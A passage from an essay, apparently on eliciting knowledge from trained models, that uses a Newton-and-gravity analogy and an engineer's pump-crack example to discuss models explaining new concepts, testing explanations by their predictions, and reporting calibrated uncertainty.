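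Finally, the model could answer in its own concepts and teach people what they mean. In Flint's world, nobody could ask about gravity because nobody had the idea. A description in terms of crystal spheres could not convey as much as one that used the new concept, so the most useful report would explain that every planet accelerates toward the Sun by an amount that falls with the square of its distance. People would then have to learn the concept, as Newton's readers did.

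Flint's difficulty applies fully here, because trainers would have to reward explanations they can't compare with the truth. They can still test what an explanation predicts. Newton's law also covers the Moon, comets and falling stones, so people who learned it from a network could check it on things that were not in the training data. They could not do this with a description that fits only the known planets. Such checks would still not distinguish between two theories that make the same predictions. The engineer also has to decide about the pump today, and a new concept might take years to learn or be too complicated for anyone to learn.

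The model could combine these answers by reporting a 49% chance of a crack and adding that its estimate doesn't distinguish cracks from loose brackets, so more alarms can't raise the figure above 75%. The engineer would then know to look at the bracket next.
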